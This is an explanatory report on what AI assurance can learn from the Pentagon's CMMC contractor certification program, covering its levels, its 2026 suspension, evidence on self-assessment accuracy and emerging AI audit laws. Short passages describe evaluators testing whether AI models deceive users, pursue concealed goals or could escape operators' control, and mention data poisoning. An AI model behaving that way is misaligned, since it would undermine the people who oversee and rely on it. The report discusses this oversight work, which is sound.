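# Lessons for AI assurance from the Pentagon's contractor cybersecurity certification program (CMMC)

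## What the Pentagon's contractor certification program is and how it works

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Defense Department's program for verifying that contractors protect the sensitive government information they hold. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the program's main stage, which would have required an assessment by an approved private firm for many defense contracts starting November 10. For now, contractors continue to assess themselves.

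Since 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which appears on its recent publications. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department gave the cost to smaller companies as its chief reason and left the underlying security duties in force. Most of those duties are older than CMMC, whose purpose was to check whether contractors had put the required protections in place.

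### Contractors and what they already owe

About 200,000 private companies supply the Pentagon with everything from weapon systems to maintenance, and roughly three-quarters are small businesses. These figures come from *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Many of the companies keep government information on their own computers, and US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign states were targeting these companies to get it.

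The rules sort this information by sensitivity. Federal contract information is material not intended for public release that the government provides, or a company generates for the government, under a contract. It excludes simple payment data. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. The government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits special handling or limits on sharing. An engineering drawing for a military aircraft part can be CUI. Classified information is covered by separate rules.

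A government-wide contract clause lists 15 basic safeguards for federal contract information. It was long numbered FAR 52.204-21, but a recent overhaul of the purchasing rules renumbered it 52.240-93, according to MSLaw Blog. The main clause for CUI is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the department's additions to the government's purchasing rules. The clause requires contractors to safeguard "covered defense information", broadly the CUI in a defense contract, and to report cyber incidents.

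The standard for adequate protection is NIST SP 800-171, published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. It contains 110 security requirements in areas such as access control, incident response and the protection of storage media, and the department has required contractors to apply them since 2016. Each company writes a system security plan describing which requirements it meets, which it still plans to meet, and how its systems connect to others.

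Before CMMC, the Defense Department mostly took companies' word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. Its Inspector General found in 2019 that companies were not applying the requirements consistently, and Congress ordered a common framework. The department established CMMC in 2020.

### The three levels

CMMC assigns contracts to levels based on the sensitivity of the information involved. The level determines how many requirements apply and who does the assessment.

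| Level | Information held | Requirements | Assessor under the program's design | What a contract may require since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year | Self-assessment |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | A private assessment firm every three years, or the company itself if the CUI is not defense related | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | The same 110 plus 24 more | A government team, every three years | No Level 3 assessment |

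The private firms that assess contractors at Level 2 are called CMMC third-party assessment organizations, or C3PAOs. The government team at Level 3 is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the department's contract management agency. The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a companion NIST publication that addresses well-resourced attackers seeking a lasting foothold in a network. CMMC added security measures only at Level 3. At Levels 1 and 2, it kept the existing requirements and made contractors show that they met them.

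The department uses private firms because of the number of assessments required. The program's governing regulation, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, describes CMMC as a viable way to conduct "the volume of assessments necessary". The department kept its own assessors for the few contracts where a breach would do the most harm, and for checking the private firms.

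The regulation provides for four phases, starting a year apart. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and during it the department normally asks for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2, which is suspended, would have made C3PAO assessments a normal condition of award for contracts involving defense-related CUI. Phase 3 would have extended the C3PAO requirement to option periods on existing contracts and made Level 3 assessments a normal requirement. Phase 4 would have covered every applicable contract from November 2028.

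When the suspension came, officials could already require third-party assessments at their discretion under Phase 1, so the department had to tell its contracting officers to remove those requirements from contracts that contained them.

### One machine shop, from contract notice to certificate

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small machine shop mills fittings for a military aircraft from drawings that count as defense-related CUI. Under the regulation as written, with Phase 2 in operation, the shop would deal with each of the program's bodies in turn.

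The process starts with the contract notice. The military office that needs the fittings chooses the CMMC level, based on factors such as the importance of the mission and the damage a leak could do, and the contracting officer states that level in the notice. If the shop works for a larger contractor instead of directly for the department, the contractor passes the requirement down to it with the drawings. The CMMC Program Management Office, which sits under the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), writes the rules for assessment, accreditation and training and supervises the private bodies that carry them out, but it has no part in choosing the level.

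Next the shop works out which of its systems the assessment will cover. Any computer that processes, stores or transmits the drawings is in scope, and so is equipment that provides security for those computers. An office machine properly separated from them is out of scope. The computer-controlled mill would normally count as "operational technology", which the regulation puts in a special category because such equipment often cannot run ordinary security software.

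The shop can then find an assessor in the online marketplace of the Cyber AB, a nonprofit that is the program's sole accreditation body. The Cyber AB approves C3PAOs, enforces a code of conduct and makes the final decision on appeals. The department pays it nothing under their contract, so it has to find its own revenue, and it must show the program office its plans for fees, licensing and partnerships. GAO reported that the Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs by December 2025.

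The Cyber AB accredits the C3PAO, which then certifies the contractor. A C3PAO can also operate for a limited time as "authorized" while it works to meet the international accreditation standard for inspection bodies. Before a C3PAO can assess anyone, DIBCAC assesses the firm's own computer systems against the same 110 requirements, because the firm will handle other companies' security details.

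The shop chooses and pays the C3PAO. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. No one who has helped the shop prepare for a CMMC assessment in the past three years may take part in this one.

The team has at least two certified assessors, including a lead assessor with more experience. They check the shop against each of the 110 requirements using more detailed statements called assessment objectives, and the shop meets a requirement only if it satisfies every objective that applies. A certified assessor from the same C3PAO who was not on the team reviews the work before the C3PAO uploads it to a government database. The C3PAO then issues the certificate.

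A company that falls somewhat short of the requirements can still receive a conditional certificate. It lists the permitted gaps in a plan of action, then has 180 days to close them and have the C3PAO check only those items. If the conditional status expires during a contract, the department can use its ordinary contractual remedies, and the company can't win further awards at that level for that system until it earns a new status (provision reproduced by CustomsMobile). A company that thinks the assessors made a mistake can appeal first to the C3PAO and then to the Cyber AB.

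When the department set out its rules in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, it stated that contracting officers would not make an award, exercise an option or extend a contract unless the company had current passing results under the program. For a company that depends on defense work, losing contracts is a much more serious threat than a critical audit report.

After the award, a senior manager at the shop, called the "affirming official", must affirm every year that the shop still meets the requirements. The affirmation goes into the Supplier Performance Risk System, the government database that also holds the company's CMMC status. An outside team assesses the shop only once every three years, so even if fully implemented, the program would have relied on the company's own word in between.

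The one check in between is that the program office can investigate and send in DIBCAC if the Cyber AB, a C3PAO or anyone who knows about the shop's security raises a doubt. If DIBCAC's findings contradict the certificate, the findings prevail, and the department marks the shop as out of compliance.

The suspension removed the middle of this sequence. The shop now assesses itself against the same 110 requirements, records the result and affirms it annually. Its contract notice may not require anything more. If its current contract requires a C3PAO certificate, the contracting officer must remove that requirement before the next option period or in the next scheduled administrative change, according to the Department of War's purchasing memo *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported that the order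 also covers DIBCAC assessments at Level 3. The department still plans what it calls select government-led assessments during the pause.

### From 2016 to December 2026

GAO's history supplies most of the dates up to the start of Phase 1.

- 2016: Companies must apply 15 safeguards to federal contract information, and defense contractors must apply 110 to CUI.
- 2020: The department establishes CMMC and contracts with the body now called the Cyber AB.
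- November 2021: The department announces a simpler version of the program.
- October 2024: The department issues the final regulation that establishes the revised program.
- November 10, 2025: Phase 1 begins.
- July 13, 2026: The department suspends Phase 2 and gives a task force 60 days to review the program.
- September and October 2026: CIO Kirsten Davies counts more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments, DefenseScoop reports; the task force outlines short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).
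- December 2026: The Department of War's program page describes CMMC as paused in Phase 1.

### Assurance markets and four conditions of credibility

AI assurance is evidence about an AI system's safety, or about an AI developer's practices, that someone produces for others to rely on. This reliance distinguishes it from ordinary testing. A developer that measures a model's dangerous abilities for its own engineers is doing research, but who did the measuring becomes important once a customer, an insurer or a government has to act on the result.

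CMMC is an assurance market, meaning that producing such evidence is a business. C3PAOs sell assessments, contractors buy them because the Defense Department otherwise refuses them contracts, and the Cyber AB decides which firms may sell. In its reply to the department's request for comments, the Cyber AB called the approach "private-sector, market-based, industry-led" and the opposite of bureaucracy. The Cyber AB's role depends on this market, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, but its description of the structure is accurate.

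The machine shop chooses and pays its assessor, even though the department bears the consequences of a wrong assessment. The department can rely on such an assessment only under four conditions: the assessors are competent, they are independent of the companies they assess, there are enough of them, and false statements have consequences.

A competent assessor can tell a control that works from one that exists only on paper. The regulation addresses competence through credentials. A certified assessor needs at least three years of cybersecurity experience, a year of assessment or audit work and a recognized qualification, and a lead assessor needs considerably more. These credentials don't show whether an assessor's findings are right. Better evidence would be whether two teams reach the same result on the same company, or how often DIBCAC overturns a C3PAO's certificate.

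An independent assessor does not stand to gain from a particular result. The regulation bans assessors from assessing their own consulting clients for three years, requires participants to disclose conflicts of interest, and keeps people who leave the Cyber AB's board or staff out of CMMC work for a year. But the company being assessed still hires and pays its assessor, so contractors may avoid a C3PAO known for failing its clients. The main defense against that pressure is supervision by the Cyber AB and the government's own assessors.

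Sufficient capacity means that every company that needs an assessment can get one before its deadline. Rules for assessors cannot ensure this, because private firms and individuals decide whether to enter the market. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), published on the day of the suspension, Davies said that there were too few assessors to complete the evaluations by November. A shortage also tends to damage the other conditions, because officials can respond by lowering the entry requirements, tolerating closer ties between assessors and clients, or issuing waivers. GAO cautioned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verification. Conversely, requiring more experience or widening the conflict rules shrinks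 the pool of assessors.

Finally, a company or assessor must expect to lose more by lying than it would gain. A company faces contractual remedies if DIBCAC finds that it does not meet the requirements, and possible liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Assessors face investigation by the Cyber AB, which must tell the department about any new case within 72 hours. Penalties can work without an outside assessor, because they apply equally to a company that has assessed itself and reported a false result. Since July 2026, the program has relied on them for much of the assurance that the certificate was meant to provide.

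## Who assesses advanced AI systems today and what the law requires

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to let outsiders check their safety practices. Illinois has passed the only such requirement, and it starts in 2028. Outsiders test these models, often before release, but by agreement with the developer.

Four kinds of assessment go by similar names and examine quite different things.

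| Kind | What the assessor examines | Usual access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Early versions of the model, sometimes with safeguards removed | The developer and the government; the public gets selected reports |
| Independent evaluation | A model's abilities and behavior | Early use of the model, plus whatever else the developer allows | The developer; the public gets a summary or the evaluator's own report |
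| Management-system certification | The company's procedures for handling AI risk | Internal documents and staff interviews | The company gets the audit report; customers see a certificate |
| Frontier audit (mostly proposed) | A developer's safety and security claims, and the practices behind them | Confidential records, staff and systems | Depends on the scheme; in Illinois, the public and the state will get a redacted report |

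### Testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that publishes the 110 requirements behind CMMC Level 2. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to the Substack post *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (frameworkbysettra, 2026), by May 2026 it had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its work focuses on national security risks, above all in cybersecurity.

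Unlike a CMMC assessment, a CAISI evaluation has no pass or fail result. CAISI's staff measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw, and report that to the developer and other parts of government. CAISI has published detailed results on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test without the company's consent, but its work on unreleased American models mostly stays private.

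On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to set up a framework for testing frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The order also explicitly rejects a licensing regime for AI development (*The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner).

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has a larger staff and a broader remit. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons, how well they can hack, and whether they show signs that they could escape their operators' control. It also tries to break the safeguards that developers add. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. Neither institute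 can compel a developer to provide a model or delay a release.

### Independent evaluators

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers or pursue goals they conceal. Some evaluators are commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills. Developers usually invite these groups to test a model in the weeks before its release, then summarize their findings in the "system card", the technical report they publish with the model. Sometimes the evaluators publish their own reports.

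Evaluators can also investigate incidents after they happen. In 2026 METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that involved OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI paid for the credits for the investigation, which used about $400,000 worth of computation on AI models. The machine shop in the CMMC example also pays its assessor, but OpenAI was supplying computation that the investigators needed to do their work.

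A CMMC assessor works from an existing list of requirements, while an AI evaluator generally has to design the test first, which is much of the difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and adds that experts agree little about which risks are most important. Because reliable evaluations are hard to build, a bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. A model that writes a working cyberattack has the ability to do so, but if a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right way to elicit it.

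### Certificates for management systems

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the closest thing in AI to an established certification business. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits a company uses to govern its use or development of AI. A private certification body reviews the company's documents, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter annual checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and large cloud providers are also certified.

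An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate resembles a CMMC Level 2 certificate in form, but less so in content. Most of the 110 CMMC requirements describe something an assessor can find present or absent, such as remote logins that require more than a password, while ISO/IEC 42001 mostly describes a process for making decisions. A company can follow that process properly and still release a dangerous model, because the standard lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Customers who ask for the certificate see little beyond its scope and dates, because the detailed audit report belongs to the company.

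### The proposed frontier audit

Proposals for frontier audits try to combine the evaluator's technical testing with the certifier's look inside the company. The most developed is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and a large group of coauthors. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier developers. Under the proposal, auditors with access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

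Audits vary enormously in depth, so the proposal sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance. The audit covers one AI system and typically lasts a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model through its programming interface, under different settings. The auditor also sees limited internal information about the system and the decisions around it.

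AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and takes months at least. The auditor examines one or more systems and the company's broader practices. The auditor has "gray-box" access to the models, meaning they can see some of a system's inner workings as well as its answers, and can remove all its safeguards to examine them. The developer also provides samples of training and testing logs, records of how it allocated computing power, parts of the training data, and information on past incidents. The auditor reads unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. Some monitoring continues throughout.

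Confidence rises again at the two higher levels. AAL-4, the highest, would involve continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tried to deceive its auditors.

A CMMC level reflects the sensitivity of a contractor's information, while an assurance level describes how much the auditor saw, and so how far anyone should trust the conclusion. If two developers received clean reports, one at AAL-1 and one at AAL-2, a buyer would have reason to treat them differently. CMMC has no equivalent grading within Level 2, where a certificate is supposed to mean the same thing whichever C3PAO issued it.

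### What the state laws require

Three states have laws that regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a threshold of computing power, which in Illinois is 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

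SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish a safety framework, assess their own models against it, and report serious incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups the two laws with parts of the EU's AI Act as laws based on self-assessment and disclosure by developers. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

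Illinois went further with a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that fail to hire an auditor.

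Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee from depending on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

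The resulting report mainly covers whether the developer substantially complied, any departures from the requirements, and the quality of its internal controls. It also names the people who did the audit and lists their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Most of what the developer has to comply with, though, is its own safety framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets those thresholds. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a framework whose thresholds were far too lax. Under CMMC, a defense contractor cannot choose the requirements it is assessed against.

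The government also sees less than under CMMC, where the assessor uploads its results to a federal database. In Illinois, the developer receives the report, removes what it considers trade secrets or security risks, and sends the state the redacted copy. State officials can request access to the report, but it can have the same redactions.

The Illinois audit is hard to place on Brundage's scale. The auditor's access to documents could amount to AAL-2, but the audit provision sets no minimum duration and does not require the auditor to test a model. Much will depend on how the first auditors interpret "generally accepted auditing standards", because the field has hardly any such standards.

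California has focused on the supply of AI assessors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that under SB 813 a state agency will convene working groups to settle standards and procedures for verifiers. Stan reported that California is to certify the verifiers by 2028. Developers can choose whether to use them, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, which named the scheme's sponsor as Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model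 of private verification.

AB 1405 has more force. The registry must exist by January 1, 2029, and from that date only auditors on it may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) gives this definition and reports the main objection, which came from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. The group argued that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory requirements tied to what models can do.

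Illinois will require frontier audits from 2028, but no body will approve the auditors. California will start registering auditors in 2029 without requiring frontier audits. The Defense Department tried to both require audits and approve auditors in a single program. Virginia's legislature has directed a commission to study licensing AI verifiers, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

### The European Union and the federal drafts

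The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the makers of models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. These makers must evaluate their models, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act itself does not require them to hire an outside assessor for any of this.

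A code of practice, finished in July 2025, comes closer. Companies can sign it as a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that accept its safety and security chapter commit to bringing in independent external evaluators. Exceptions apply, for instance, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception allows for a possible shortage of evaluators. Signatories send their safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which since August 2026 has also had enforcement powers, including evaluating a model itself or appointing experts to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

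Congress has passed no equivalent law, but two House members, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, have published a draft known as GAAIA. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and implement catastrophic risk plans before deploying new models, and would give CAISI the power to make rules, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*. It would also require assessment by an independent third party. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* observes that this requirement is stricter than the EU's rules, which rely on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the EU treats general-purpose AI separately.

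Other jurisdictions are moving toward published safety frameworks. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees a consensus forming around them in American states and abroad, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. There is much broader agreement that developers should write down their safety practices than that someone else should check them.

### Section 1513 and the link to CMMC

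Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. "To the maximum extent feasible", the department must build the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programs, including CMMC, and must draw on NIST's 800 series of publications, which includes SP 800-171. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

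The framework will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a contract. It covers the AI system and what goes into making it, including source code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The listed dangers include insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. The most capable systems will face the strictest requirements, which must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. This goes well beyond CMMC Level 2. Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

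Section 1513 concerns whether someone could steal or corrupt an AI system, not whether the system is safe to use when nobody has interfered with it, which is what most evaluators study. It requires contractors to implement the department's best practices but does not mention outside assessors, so a third-party check would come only through the connection to CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (January 2026) treats that connection as mandatory, but the statute's phrase "to the maximum extent feasible" leaves the department some room to build something else.

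Little has visibly happened since. The law sets no deadline for the framework itself, but it required a status update to congressional committees, not the public, within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. That date had passed when the Washington Examiner published *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary on the provision. Elevate Consult's *AI Framework for CMMC*, which postdates the July suspension, describes the framework as still in development. Elevate, which sells compliance advice, nonetheless lists AI controls that contractors should expect, such as filtering a model's inputs and logging its outputs, but the list is a forecast because no framework has been published. Crowell & Moring noted that CMMC also began with a clause in a defense authorization act, for fiscal 2020, and took years to complete.

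Because of the suspension, if the department added AI security requirements to CMMC in its present form, a company storing model weights for the Pentagon would generally assess for itself how well it protects them and affirm the result.

Two neighboring provisions keep more of the work inside the government. Section 1512 calls for a Defense Department-wide AI security policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1533 creates a department team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed adding reporting requirements for large AI contractors and voluntary guidance, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

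## Deciding whether companies can assess themselves

*Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), the Cyber AB's reply to the Defense Department's request for comments, lists three ways for the department to learn whether contractors protect its information: self-assessment, government inspection and third-party certification. It dismisses self-assessment as "a failed methodology" and government inspection of the whole industry as infeasible. The Cyber AB runs the remaining option, third-party certification, so it has an interest in this conclusion. CMMC as designed used all three, one for each level, and the practical question was how many contractors needed an outside check.

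The Cyber AB is probably right about government inspection. When the department created DIBCAC in 2019, its parent agency, DCMA, was relying on a handful of volunteers on 120-day assignments and advertising for the team's first 46 permanent staff. Even if only a fraction of the department's contractors hold CUI, a team of that size could visit very few of them. The case for private assessors therefore depended on how badly self-assessment was working.

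### The 2019 audit

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI on their own networks. The Inspector General published the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) a year later, and GAO describes CMMC as the department's response to that audit.

The auditors selected 26 companies from 12,075 that had contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government networks. They assessed the remaining nine and added a tenth from an earlier audit to see whether it had fixed its problems. One of the ten used government equipment, so the auditors looked only at a security incident there, and the findings on security controls come from the other nine.

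At those nine the auditors interviewed managers and engineers, tested settings, and compared scans of the same network taken a few months apart.

| Weakness | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Sessions locked too late, or too many failed logins allowed | 8 |
| Multifactor authentication not enforced | 7 |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 |
| Known vulnerabilities not fixed in time | 6 |
| CUI on removable media not protected | 6 |
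| No proper reports of activity on the system | 3 |
| Access not limited to what a person's job required | 3 |
| No scanning for vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Weak physical security | 2 |

When the audit began, all nine companies fell short on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a token, as well as a password. Two fixed the problem during the audit. One company found 638 vulnerabilities in a July 2018 scan, and 432 of them, including 37 rated critical, remained in September. One official said his company had no plan for fixing its vulnerabilities because it had too many to track.

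The sample was small and not statistical, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the 12,075 companies had the same problems. Some findings also applied a stricter standard than the contracts did. The auditors compared passwords and locking times with the department's internal rules, which call for 15 characters and 15 minutes, while NIST SP 800-171 sets no number for either. The Chief Information Officer's staff objected to this. The objection doesn't apply to the findings on multifactor authentication, scanning and patching, because NIST SP 800-171 plainly requires all three.

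The auditors also asked the contracting offices what they had done to check compliance. A Navy lawyer thought one company's own certification was sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed two companies were fully compliant because they had written system security plans, although those plans described how the companies planned to fix their weaknesses. The Army's representative for another company did not know the cybersecurity clause. An official at one contractor recalled the department saying that it would not verify compliance at all. The department kept no list of the contractors that held CUI, so it could not identify them.

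The audit examined self-assessment in its weakest form, when companies had no standard way to report a score and were unlikely to be inspected. It is poor evidence about a system in which companies file scores, executives sign for them and inspectors sometimes come. The later government assessments are more useful for judging that kind of system.

### Reported scores and verified ones

DIBCAC and its parent agency began reviewing about 300 contractors in 2019, Federal News Network reported. John Ellis, the official who described the reviews, worried that companies were not doing what they had said they would do, which gave both them and the government a false sense of security. He told a panel that only a quarter of the companies assessed complied with NIST SP 800-171, according to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*. David McKeown, then a senior official in the CIO's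 office, said less precisely in Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022) that most vendors fail.

The failures were often basic. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, ranked the requirements that companies missed most often. The top three were approved encryption, multifactor authentication and fixing system flaws, in that order, and scanning for vulnerabilities was fifth. Three years earlier, the Inspector General's findings had included three of these four.

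A 25 percent pass rate doesn't mean that the other 75 percent of companies reported falsely, because a company can fail the standard and say so. Scores run from 110, for full compliance, down to −203, and a company that files a score of 20 has told the department that it is far from compliant. Testing whether self-assessments are honest or accurate requires both the reported score and the verified score for the same company.

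Some contractors have reported scores far above their actual ones. LOGZONE, an Alabama company with Navy contracts, reported a perfect 110, but DIBCAC scored it at −170, according to Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* (2026). MORSE Corp reported 104 when its actual score was −142, according to DTC's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). These cases are known because both companies settled with the Justice Department, so they are a bad guide to the ordinary contractor. DIBCAC's wider results are not a random sample either. A DCMA official had told the Inspector General that the agency would pick companies according to risk, since it could not review them all.

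Comparing filed scores with DIBCAC's for a random sample of a few hundred contractors would have shown how large the typical error is, at far less cost than assessing everyone. Without that comparison, there is strong evidence that most companies DIBCAC checked fell short of the requirements, but weaker evidence about how accurately companies report their scores. Some were wrong by more than 200 points, and nobody can say how many. The department's own scoring method assigns "low" confidence to any score a company gives itself, as the consultancy ITG explains.

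### What contractors say about their own scores

In August 2026, a month after the suspension, two companies published surveys of contractors. Both companies sell products or services that contractors buy to comply, so they benefit if contractors feel unready.

The larger survey came from CyberSheath, a compliance services firm that hired Merrill Research to question 302 contractors in May, before the suspension. MeriTalk (2026) reported that average self-reported scores rose from −12 in 2024 to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Among contractors that had submitted a score, the share that was extremely or very confident in its accuracy fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026. A third of the contractors had not submitted a score.

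CyberSheath's *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026) presents contractors' doubts about their own scores as a gap between what they report and what they can prove. The doubts could also be a good sign, because a company preparing for a real assessment learns how much evidence an assessor will want and may start to question its score. In 2024, 94 percent were confident in their scores even though the average was below zero, so many were confident in a failing score, and some of those scores may have been accurate. Doubt does not show that a score is wrong, or whether it is too high or too low.

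In the same survey, 63 percent of the contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt, and 97 percent had used an outside adviser or service provider to prepare. These companies were early, motivated and well advised, yet more than a third did not pass the first time. Some must have been surprised, since few companies would pay for an assessment they expected to fail.

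For the second survey, the data security company Kiteworks (2026) questioned 273 organizations in the days after the suspension. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* quotes a company executive saying that readiness drops from 77 to 60 when its two halves, confidence and evidence, are multiplied instead of averaged. This headline number should be ignored, because the drop would appear even if confidence and evidence matched perfectly. For example, 77 percent of 77 percent is 59.

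The Kiteworks survey's one useful result is that respondents who were "very confident" they understood the suspension scored no better when tested than those who were only "somewhat confident". Both groups averaged 2.48 out of 4, according to MeriTalk. The test covered the rules, not network security, but it suggests that a contractor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the contractor is right.

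### Misunderstanding, optimism and fraud

A company may report a false score because it misread the requirement, judged itself too leniently, or lied. These causes need different remedies, a distinction the term "self-assessment" tends to obscure.

Contractors often misunderstood the requirements in 2019. NDIA's *The State of Compliance* (2019), a presentation at an industry workshop, reported that contractors had put in place an average of 39 percent of the controls and listed "misunderstanding the controls" among the causes. In the Inspector General's audit, the system administrator at one small company believed that multifactor authentication was not standard for small businesses and that the information on the company's removable drives was not sensitive enough to encrypt. A competent outside assessor would correct both errors, but so would a good guide, which is much cheaper. The DoD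 Office of Inspector General later published a special report on common weaknesses so that contractors could look for them before attesting to compliance. Contractors also seem to be learning. In the CyberSheath survey, 40 percent rated the requirements as very hard to understand in 2026, down from 54 percent in 2024.

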